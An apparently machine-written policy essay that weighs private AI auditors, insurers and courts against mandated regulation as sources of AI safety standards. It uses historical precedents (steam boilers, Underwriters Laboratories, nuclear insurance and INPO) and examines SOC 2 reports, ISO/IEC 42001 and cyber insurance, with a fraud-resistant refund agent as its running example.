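# Private AI auditors and evaluators as a source of safety standards, compared with mandated regulation

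## How private auditors, insurers and courts could produce safety standards

AI assurance means giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim about an AI system or the company behind it. The claim may be narrow, such as that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, or it may cover how a whole company handles danger. Buyers, insurers and the public can rarely check such claims themselves, because the technology is hard to interpret and developers keep most of the evidence private. In older industries, private laboratories, accountants and insurers do much of the checking for a fee, while public agencies do some of it under law. Both groups have begun to work on AI. The private side is already large, but its quality is uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 500 assurance firms in the United Kingdom alone, few if any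 of which are certified by the national accreditation service.

Governments have to decide how much to rely on the market for private AI auditing and evaluation, and how much to write and enforce safety rules themselves. Those who favor the market hope that courts, insurers and auditors, each acting for their own reasons, could together produce a standard of safe practice without a legislature having to draft it.

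### The terms, with one example

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle customer payments. The agent reads complaints, decides whether to give a refund and sends the money, mostly with no person watching. Its developer tells the shops that use it that fraudsters cannot talk it into paying them.

An evaluation tests what the agent can do or how it behaves. A tester might send it a thousand fraudulent refund requests and count how many it pays. An audit is an independent check of the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The auditor would ask who ran the thousand tests, whether the shops use the version that passed, and which employees can switch the fraud filter off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advocates such audits for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and calls for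 auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". The payment agent probably runs on a model that another company trained. In such cases, the paper points out, an audit of the agent's developer is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model as well.

A technical standard is a published set of requirements or test methods, and it is voluntary until a law, a contract or an insurer demands it. One might require that the agent pay no more than one fraudulent request in a thousand. Certification is an outside body's statement that the agent, or its developer, meets the standard. StandardsPortal's *Glossary*, an American reference, defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that a body is competent to carry out tasks such as testing, inspection or certification. In Britain UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that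 certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Accreditors need standards to work from, but *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes those for AI assurance as limited in number and scope.

### From lawsuit to standard

Supporters of the market approach argue that better standards could begin with lawsuits. For example, the shops might sue if the payment agent sent a large sum to fraudsters.

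1. A court makes the developer pay for the harm.
2. Developers who fear the next such bill buy liability insurance.
3. The insurer now owes the money when an agent fails, so it needs to tell careful developers from careless ones. If it charged everyone the same, the careful would overpay and leave.
4. A sales brochure will not settle the matter, so the insurer asks for an audit.
5. After enough audits and claims, insurers know which safeguards prevent losses and write them into a common standard.
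6. Shops ask for the certificate before they buy, and judges use the standard as a guide to what a reasonable developer does. The next court then has a clearer idea of when to make a developer pay.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper on culpability in AI systems, calls a shorter version of this a "virtuous cycle". Trout and colleagues develop it in detail for AI agents. Their lead author has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because he or she works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that maintains one of the competing standards.

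An invented example shows how insurance is meant to reward safeguards. A developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $500m loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500m = $5m a year, which an insurer with no costs or profit would charge as the premium. A safeguard, perhaps a second system that checks every large refund, costs $2m a year and halves the chance of the loss, so the expected loss falls to $2.5m. The insurer will not cut the premium on the developer's word, so the developer pays $0.2m a year for an audit that proves the safeguard exists. The developer now pays $2.5m + $2m + $0.2m = $4.7m a year, which is $0.3m less than before. It saves money only if the insurer passes on more than $2.2m of the $2.5m fall in expected loss.

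An uninsured developer that could pay the $500m would buy the safeguard even without an audit, because spending $2m would save it $2.5m. Insurance weakens that motive (economists call this moral hazard), and the audit restores it. The loop therefore improves on plain liability only where developers already take too little care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives reasons to think that frontier developers do: some could not pay for a catastrophe they caused, all are racing for market share, rivals capture much of the benefit of one firm's safety research, and young companies tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. Trout concludes that insurers could help considerably but are unlikely to do so unless policymakers intervene.

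### What each step assumes

Insurance depends on courts making developers pay for the losses their agents cause. A victim has to discover that an agent caused the loss and then win a legal claim. Developers who don't expect to be held liable have little to insure. In its comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI wrote that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

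Insurers must then offer enough cover. According to Trout and colleagues, stand-alone AI policies currently pay up to $50m, which is a tenth of the loss in the example. Such a policy would cost about $0.5m in expectation, and the safeguard would cut the premium by only $0.25m, barely more than the audit fee. The developer would gain the other $2.25m of benefit only if it would actually pay the remaining $450m itself.

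Premiums must also depend on how careful a firm is, and the sceptics' best evidence that they won't comes from cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurers never learned to assess their clients' security and mostly set prices by revenue and industry, so a firm with better defences paid no less. They expect AI insurers to do the same. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that testers can probe live AI systems quite cheaply, and that even a crude premium restrains reckless expansion because it rises with the scale of deployment. But a premium based only on scale doesn't reward safeguards. The payment agent's developer would spend $7m with the safeguard and $5m without it, and nobody would have a reason to commission the audits that are supposed to produce a standard.

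The audit must be accurate, which requires skill, access and a willingness to disappoint the client. Under the usual auditee-pays model, the client both chooses and pays the auditor. In an inquiry into AI accountability by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, some commenters warned that paying clients can "capture" auditors regardless of formal independence rules. Trout and colleagues propose insurers as the remedy. An insurer that relies on a bad audit must pay any resulting claims, whereas an assurance firm has little money at stake in its verdict.

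Audits and claims can produce a standard only if insurers share what they learn and the lessons stay valid, and neither is assured. Schwarcz and Wolff observe that insurers may avoid collecting detailed records of incidents because plaintiffs could obtain them. The lessons may also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, while ISO, the international standards body, is likely to revise its standards about every five years. They propose using fresh test results where claims history is missing and revising standards much faster. That is sensible, but it alters the theory, because the early standards would be based on what testers found, with little proof yet that the same measures prevent losses.

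Finally, buyers and courts must treat the standard as reasonable care. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that under US common law a certificate will almost never decide a case. Judges weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would prevent, a comparison known as the Hand formula. On the figures above, a court would compare the safeguard's $2m cost with the $2.5m of harm it would prevent, and could find a developer who skipped it negligent even if the developer was certified. The audit file may still help the defence, since it records what the developer tested and when. A legislature can also create a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, but this risks fixing in law a standard that has little to do with actual danger.

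### Who checks and who compels

Debates about "private" against "mandated" oversight run two questions together. One is who carries out the check. The other is who, if anyone, can force a company to undergo it. The main arrangements form a range:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who compels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer | Usually nobody | A supplier's declaration of conformity |
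| Voluntary audit | An auditor that the developer picks and pays | Nobody, though a buyer or insurer may insist | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Designated auditors | Private bodies that a government licenses or appoints | Depends on the scheme; some offer legal protection instead of compulsion | Proposed independent verification organisations |
| Compulsory private audit | An independent private firm | The law | Yearly audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act |
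| Public testing | The regulator's own staff | The law | Safety certification of aircraft in the United States |

Self-assessment has precedent. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes the supplier's own declaration among the recognised procedures. Designated auditors remain largely a proposal for AI. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants governments to license them so that insurers no longer have to guess at the risk. California's SB 813 takes a similar approach, also known as regulatory markets.

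Who requires a safety check and who performs it are separate questions. The Digital Services Act requires checks that private firms carry out. In Britain and the United States, government institutes have tested frontier models before release in pilots that developers joined voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Public regulation can also leave companies to check themselves. American aviation law is strict, yet Brundage and colleagues count the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about how much self-certification it had come to allow.

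Public and private bodies can also share the work of a single audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and splits each audit into devising it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess the auditors. Public involvement tends to be greater where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are poorly understood, the information is sensitive and checks are expensive. The study describes these arrangements but does not measure whether they work. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, and that private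 firms carry out most governance and security audits under public oversight.

The main arguments for private auditors are speed and expertise. Frontier systems change within months, and Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who can test them, partly because private firms pay better. They add that having many auditors prevents any one institution from controlling all oversight. But skilled testers are scarce everywhere, and one large AI company told NTIA that they are concentrated inside private AI labs.

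Only the state can compel developers to undergo audits. A developer who expects a poor result may decline a voluntary one, leaving its more careful competitors with an expense it avoids. A public inspector also doesn't depend on the company to renew a contract. How much danger the public should accept is a political decision, and an insurer and its client lack an elected government's standing to make it. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance will change how companies protect their models, but the rules they suggest would require companies to report harms and perform audits and tests, work that private firms could do. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. The two camps disagree more about whether to compel companies than about who should carry out the audits.

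### Four questions for any check

The labels "private" and "public" reveal less about an arrangement than who sets the test, who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad finding.

A safety audit differs from a compliance audit, which checks whether listed controls exist and operate but doesn't establish whether the product is safe. Trout and colleagues illustrate the difference with cars, where checking that a car has brakes is not the same as checking that it stops within a given distance. In a typical compliance audit of the payment agent, the developer would choose much of the list, pay the auditor and hand over policies and records showing that a fraud filter is in place. A safety audit needs a pass mark that the developer did not choose, and an auditor who can attack the working agent, read its logs and question the staff. Who pays the auditor does not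 by itself determine which kind of audit it is, but it affects how hard the auditor will look. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a given audit deserves.

The $0.2m audit in the worked example was a compliance audit. It confirmed that the safeguard existed, but the insurer needed other evidence that the safeguard halves the risk. Long experience can provide that evidence for sprinklers or smoke alarms. For a new kind of AI agent, somebody has to test it with the thousand fraudulent requests, and a bad result has to have a consequence, such as a higher premium, a refusal of cover or a halt to sales. If one request in twenty gets through and the agent stays on the market with the same certificate at the same price, the shops are no safer than before the test.

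## Boilers, electrical goods and nuclear plants: insurers as safety inspectors

Supporters of AI insurance rely heavily on historical examples. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s, funded a laboratory that began testing electrical goods in the 1890s, and have covered nuclear power stations since 1957. All of these technologies became safer, but it is hard to establish how much insurers contributed, because governments were working on the same dangers and had sometimes started decades earlier.

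### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when its metal can no longer hold the steam pressure, often because the water has run low and the fire has weakened the exposed plates. Many early victims were steamboat passengers, and Congress passed two laws to protect them. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) reconstructed explosions and traffic on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 to see whether the laws had worked.

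Under the 1838 law, local judges appointed the inspectors, boat owners paid them $5 a visit, and nobody told them what to look for. Many visits were perfunctory or fraudulent, and the law had no measurable effect on explosions. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service that the government paid for. Once a year its inspectors filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working level, which makes a weak boiler leak or crack without exploding. Explosions fell sharply. Langlois and his co-authors also projected the earlier trend forward, to estimate what would have happened without the law:

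| Year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Projection without the 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The projection falls as well, because steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. Builders had learned to make better boilers, and a new kind of pump kept the water level up while a boat was docked. By 1860 the gap had narrowed considerably, so the law may partly have sped up an improvement that was coming anyway. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research mattered more than federal inspection. In the 1830s the government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions, and its experiments included blowing up boilers in a quarry.

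Boilers on land had much less supervision. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that most states had laws providing for some form of inspection, but that it amounted to almost nothing. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) had opened three years earlier. At the time, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, most people dismissed explosions as acts of God.

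The company sold inspection and insurance as one product. HSB says the insurance gave owners a reason to let the inspector in and guaranteed the quality of his work, since the company would pay if he missed something. By 1869 it had 2,500 boilers under its care. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that when a plate ruptured on one in Providence, an inspector examined the damage at once and the company paid for the repair. The company also issued specifications for building and maintaining boilers, and HSB's *The Company* claims that industry quickly adopted them.

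National figures don't show a quick drop in boiler explosions. HSB's history puts explosions in the 1850s at almost one every four days, or roughly 90 a year. The company's records for 1880, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries. The engineering handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and describes the ten-year average as about the same. But the number of boilers was growing fast, reaching about 100,000 by 1890 according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Typical pressures had also risen from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch since 1850. The risk per boiler may therefore have fallen even as the total rose. The totals also mix insured and uninsured boilers, so they can't show whether HSB's customers had fewer explosions. Even if they did, the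 reason may be that careful owners were more likely to buy a policy.

Stronger boiler laws followed a disaster in March 1905, when an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no state had a proper boiler code at the time. Massachusetts appointed a five-man board to write one and published its rules in 1908. ASME published its own 114-page code in 1915, and most states later wrote it into law. Owners in those states could then no longer avoid the rules by going without insurance. The National Board, which represents boiler inspectors, counted 2,087 incidents in North America in 1996, but this figure is hard to compare with older ones because it includes many failures far milder than an explosion.

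Boilers suited insurers well because explosions were hard to hide or dispute, and there were enough of them to learn from. Iron under pressure also fails for the same reasons year after year, so an inspector's experience stayed useful. Yet after about forty years of private inspection before the Brockton explosion, states still found that they needed their own rules.

### Electrical goods

Electric wiring brought a new fire hazard into buildings that insurers already covered. In 1894 an engineer, William Merrill, signed his first test report in a Chicago laboratory with $350 of equipment, according to UL's *129 Years*. The next year the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, funded his work, and his staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) traces how the laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL),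 the best-known product tester in the United States.

The insurers paid UL's fixed costs. Their president told members in 1912 that the National Board had paid for UL's buildings and took no rent or dividends, while manufacturers paid for the testing of their own goods. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints the speech. From 1916 UL was funded entirely by manufacturers' fees. Critics of AI auditing distrust this model, in which the auditee pays the auditor.

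Lytton nevertheless counts UL as a reliable certifier, and his account suggests why the fees did limited damage. UL charged the same whether a product passed or failed, and a council of people with no commercial interest in the product had to approve each result. UL rotated its inspectors in larger districts and forbade staff to take gifts. Manufacturers also had little to gain from finding a more lenient laboratory, because UL dominated the market and fire insurers required UL-approved building materials as a condition of cover. Lytton contrasts UL with the private food auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

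UL also kept checking products after the first test. Merrill told a fire-safety meeting in 1914 that a laboratory test of a single sample was "of itself, insufficient", because a factory could let quality slip afterwards. His inspectors therefore visited about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary, and attached labels only to goods that matched the approved sample. For some industries they also collected products that had been in use for months or years and tested them again. Merrill put the number of labels at 40 million for the previous year, up from a few thousand when the service began nine years earlier (address reproduced in Schulte, 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). Lytton gives a figure of 500 million by 1922.

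Local governments then copied UL's standards into their building codes, which made the mark hard to avoid. Trout and colleagues note that electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico now require some products to carry a listing from an approved third party. *The Market for Safety*, a 1996 article from the University of West Georgia, treats this as proof of a market success that regulators merely imitate. UL did come first, and its engineers knew more than city officials did, but a code also binds builders who have no insurer to please. Even Brundage and colleagues conclude from the history of product testing that full participation has often required a legal mandate. The director of the federal Bureau of Standards also sat on the council that approved UL's results.

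The courts' role was to hear antitrust complaints against the insurers, which is not the role that supporters of AI liability have in mind. In December 1911 a maker of fire hose sued the National Board, alleging that the insurers and their associates had damaged its business and formed a monopoly in restraint of trade. By May 1912 a judge had struck out some of the allegations and let others stand. UL has since defeated antitrust claims, according to Lytton, but the complaint was reasonable to raise. If insurers can keep a dangerous hose off the market by withholding approval, they can also keep out a safe hose made by an unwelcome competitor.

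The evidence that UL's standards spread is stronger than the evidence that they prevented fires, because a count of labels can't show how many buildings would otherwise have burned. Lytton warns that his two examples, fire safety and kosher food, don't support a general preference for private regulation. The political scientist Ross Cheit compared four pairs of public and private standards for products such as woodstoves and gas heaters. According to Brown University's summary of his book, some of the private standards were surprisingly strict, while government was better placed to survey accidents in the field and pay for research.

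Fire insurers also had reason to care mainly about fire. In 1943 they worked with fire-protection bodies and the federal government on a standard for insulating boilers and heaters. It approved nine kinds of insulation, eight of which contained asbestos. Maines recounts in *Engineering Standards as Collaborative Projects* that hundreds of building codes adopted the standard between 1943 and 1991. It may have protected against fire, but it spread a material that causes lung disease and cancer, and the government's involvement did not prevent the mistake.

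### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers started with almost no accidents to study, unlike boiler and fire insurers, who had plenty. Trout explains that electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 partly to get them building. The Act makes the plant operator liable for an accident regardless of fault, requires it to carry insurance and caps the total liability. Insurers responded by pooling their capacity in American Nuclear Insurers, which has what Trout describes as a state-sanctioned monopoly.

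The current figures come from the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal agency that licenses and inspects American reactors. Private insurers cover the first $500m of an accident. If that runs out, the operators of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158m for each one, plus a 5% surcharge of $7.9m if necessary:

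$0.5bn + 95 × ($158m + $7.9m) ≈ $16.3bn

Beyond that amount, Congress decides whether to provide more. Insurers bear only about 3% of the maximum bill and the operators bear nearly all the rest, so each operator has a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

No American nuclear accident has come close to the limit. Insurers paid about $71m over the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and about $507m for all claims since 1957. Trout finds that they carefully price each site separately and appear to have priced their share of the risk accurately. This is some evidence that insurers can handle rare disasters, although the policy limit meant they did not have to price the worst ones.

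Three Mile Island also led the industry to inspect itself. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant had met essentially the same fault, and a shift supervisor had worked out what was wrong. Nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry, according to Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that after the accident the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a presidential panel.

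INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team judges the plant against standards that often go beyond the legal minimum, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. Between visits, INPO monitors data that managers can also use to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, as one of its executives explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). If a company ignores a serious finding, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive, then with the company's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account.

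The utilities collectively own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants themselves. INPO passes its evaluation reports to NEIL, and the results affect what members pay. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes a ratings agency as saying that NEIL underwrites essentially all such cover in the United States. A plant with a bad report therefore can't easily switch insurers.

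Devanney makes the boldest case for private inspection, arguing that INPO is "far more effective than the NRC" and that operations would not deteriorate if the NRC disappeared. In its chapter of the NRC report, INPO reports that the median plant now scores above 93% on a standard measure of its ability to generate electricity, and that workers' radiation doses are near record lows. But the NRC ordered new emergency procedures after the same accident and increased its attention to staff training, so INPO's contribution to these trends can't be separated from the regulator's. INPO also admits that its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

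Much of INPO's power also rests on law. The NRC requires each reactor site to hold at least $1.06bn of property insurance, which is why the insurer's opinion matters so much. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules and the utility doesn't report it, INPO must make sure the NRC is told. The NRC accepts training programs approved through INPO's accreditation process, which saves public inspectors some work, and it investigates if a program loses that approval. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but only as a supplement to government oversight, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

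Devanney also criticizes INPO, which he calls a bloated monopoly controlled by large utilities. He would replace it with competing inspectors whom insurers must approve. Competition might cut costs, but it would also let plants look for a more lenient inspector, and the insurers' approval would be the only safeguard against that.

### What would carry over to AI

Boiler insurers could learn from their claims, but AI insurers would learn very little about catastrophes from theirs. With about 200 explosions a year among 100,000 boilers, an insurer covering 2,500 of them would expect five a year. A safeguard that halved the rate would reduce the number of explosions over a decade from 50 to roughly 25. If five frontier developers each faced a 1% yearly chance of a $500m loss, as in the earlier example, there would be a 61% chance of no loss in a decade. A safeguard that halved the risk would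 raise that chance to 78%. The insurer could therefore learn almost nothing about the safeguard from a decade without losses, and the developers would have replaced their models many times by then.

Smaller AI losses are more like boiler losses. Agents that send refunds to fraudsters could produce many claims, and testers can provoke failures deliberately, as the Franklin Institute did with boilers in its quarry. *Operational Agency* reports that insurers struggle to price AI because it is opaque and unpredictable, but boilers were also poorly understood at first. It is harder to establish what a passed test proves. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure has shown a margin of strength. Unlike steam, however, fraudsters adapt to the test, so an agent that refuses a thousand known tricks may still fall for a new one.

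UL's factory visits are probably the most useful precedent for products that change within months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. An auditor could follow Merrill's example and continually check that the system on sale matches the one that passed. This would require standing access to the developer's systems and could be expensive. Even a small change to a model may alter its behavior in unexpected areas, so the auditor might have to repeat most of the tests.

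UL also had powerful backers, because property owners wanted fire insurance and insurers insisted on approved goods. AI insurance is still a small market, and many developers could ignore an insurer's refusal to cover them. Even with more power, AI insurers would have little reason to write standards against harms their policies don't cover, a weakness that the asbestos standard exposed.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the most direct parallel for catastrophic risks. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that lawmakers should likewise assign clear liability for AI and make insurance compulsory, with government handling uninsurable risks. Trout doesn't claim that insurers could fully replace regulation. An AI version of the operators' pool would have far fewer members. If six developers had to match the nuclear operators' combined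 share, each would owe about $2.6bn after a disaster, compared with $166m per reactor. The largest companies could perhaps afford that, but a young one might go bankrupt and leave the others to pay its share.

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology object that AI lacks clear physical limits and that its disasters may not be single, obvious events. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that the objection concerns nuclear weapons and that power stations are a fairer comparison. The reply is only partly convincing, because a reactor accident also happens at a definite place and time. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what would count as an AI incident for insurance purposes, and an insurance pool can't pay until its members agree on that.

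INPO's peer pressure depends on companies believing that one firm's accident would hurt them all. AI developers might come to believe this. Brundage and colleagues cite the contaminated baby formula that one Chinese producer sold in 2008, which damaged trust in all Chinese milk for at least a decade. But American utilities seldom competed for customers when they founded INPO, so they could lend each other staff and admit mistakes without losing sales. Frontier AI developers would be revealing unreleased models and embarrassing failures to their closest rivals. Strict confidentiality might persuade them to take part, as it persuaded the utilities. The public can accept that secrecy more easily at nuclear plants because the NRC sends its own inspectors and can order operators to change their practices, while no American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI.

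## SOC 2 reports and cyber insurance: private assurance in computer security

Computer security already has the private auditing and insurance that some people want for AI. Accountants examine companies' security controls for a fee, and insurers pay when the controls fail. For years the American government hoped that insurers would make detailed security rules unnecessary.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

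A business that hands its data to a payroll company or a cloud provider can't easily inspect the provider's computers, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the national accountancy body, introduced the System and Organization Controls (SOC) family of reports in 2011. In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls over its customers' data are well designed and effective. Many large customers won't buy software without this report, which makes SOC 2 the most common compliance audit in the software business.

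Suppose a chain of shops asks the developer of the refund agent for a SOC 2 report. The developer first decides which of its systems the report will cover. It then picks from five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles transactions completely and accurately). A report may cover one category or all five, as AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

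The AICPA publishes Trust Services Criteria for each category. These state broad aims, and the developer chooses its own controls to meet them. For example, to keep unauthorized people out of the system, the developer might require staff to log in with both a password and a code from their phone (multi-factor authentication). The AICPA also lists "points of focus" under each criterion as a guide, but a company's controls don't have to address every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

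Before the audit, the developer writes a description of the system and its controls, and its managers vouch for the description in writing. For a Type I report, the auditor judges only whether the controls are suitably designed. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months. Type II is much more informative, and Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a vendor's guide, advises many companies to plan for it directly.

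Type II testing relies on samples, so its strength depends on how many cases the auditor checks. Suppose the developer forgets to close the accounts of one in twenty departing employees. An auditor who checks 25 departures has a 0.95²⁵ ≈ 28% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 100 departures would cut that chance below 1% but take four times as much work.

Finally, the auditor gives an opinion and lists the tests and their results. Pawlicki says that a SOC 2 report offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, but that it isn't a certification, because companies differ in what they include and there is no single set of controls that they have all passed. If a control failed, the auditor reports the failure, and customers decide whether it matters to them.

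The chain of shops could receive a clean report and still lose money to fraudsters. The report covers only a past period and the systems that the developer chose to include. It also relies on the shops to run some controls themselves. A 2024 benchmark study, summarised in Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting*, found that the average SOC 2 report left 8.9 controls to the customer. Most importantly, SOC 2 doesn't require anyone to test whether the agent refuses fraudulent refunds. The processing integrity category comes closest to covering this, but the developer can leave it out. If the developer includes it, the auditor might confirm that a manager reviews a list of refunds every Friday without trying to trick the agent.

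### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, deals with AI directly, but certification under it covers a company's management system, not its models. This system consists of the policies, job roles and routines a company uses to assess the risks of its AI, decide what to do about them and correct mistakes. A company may omit any of the controls listed in the standard if it can justify doing so. A certification body reads the documents, visits to check that staff follow them, returns for yearly checks and repeats the full audit after three years.

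The refund agent's developer could earn the certificate by showing that a named manager assesses the risk of fraud before each release, records the result and acts on it. This has some value, because a company where nobody is responsible for fraud will probably be slow to fix it. But the standard sets no limit on how many fraudulent requests an agent may pay, so two developers with failure rates of one in a thousand and one in twenty could hold the same certificate.

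### Fast and easy reports

In 2026 the accountancy profession began to warn publicly that many SOC 2 reports might not meet even the limited aims of a compliance audit. Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for the examination, and some promise results within weeks or even hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The software connects to a client's systems and collects evidence automatically, so the client doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, by a corporate security chief, credits such tools with opening SOC 2 to start-ups that previously couldn't afford it.

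Most of the vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the opinions. Some have built networks of small accounting firms that can, and advertise thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a firm are identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman and the other auditors in the article compete for the same work, so they have an interest in persuading clients that cheap reports are bad. Still, the AICPA took the problem seriously enough to act against its own profession.

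The AICPA acted through peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other firms. Reviewers had often looked at only one SOC 2 file, which made it hard to tell whether a firm was reusing a template. In May 2026 the AICPA told them to look for warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines. Reviewers who find these signs may pull about five files from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm ignored its clients' particular risks, the work is "nonconforming" and the firm may have to submit completed work to outside review, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA also warned accountants about contracts that let a software vendor control the scope, timing or evidence, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. Peer review can't catch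 people who sign reports without a licence, although Pawlicki points out that they are breaking state law.

The best-known accusation of fabrication concerns Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300m. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous article accused Delve of inventing evidence of security controls and producing identical audit reports. Delve denied this and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Several clients said they were moving to rivals, and the company and its backer Y Combinator "parted ways", as Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports. These reactions damaged Delve but don't prove the allegation.

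Similar wording doesn't prove it either, because two companies that use the same cloud service may properly have the same controls. Identical risk assessments for a hospital supplier and a games company would be harder to explain. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggests that a claim of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations is another warning sign.

Even an honest, careful SOC 2 auditor currently works from criteria that barely cover AI. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision with points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, training data and "prompt manipulation", which a fraudster would use to trick the refund agent. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A second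 consultation covers how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, November 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AICPA is also working with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The draft is an improvement, but it places the AI material mostly in points of focus. If the present rule continues, a company's controls won't have to address every point, and a developer could still receive a clean report even if nobody has tested its agent by attacking it. The timetable is also slow. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimate, agents will handle tasks about eleven times as long by the time the criteria take effect.

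### What cyber insurers asked and learned

Supporters of AI insurance would expect insurers to be stricter than accountants, because insurers lose money when a client's defences fail. Cyber insurance has long been a test of that expectation.

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits over data breaches. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, and people who learned that their data had been exposed began to sue. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, which Schwarcz and Wolff cite, found that the average breached firm spent $1.07m on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers offered to cover the legal bills and later extended their policies to other attacks, including ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

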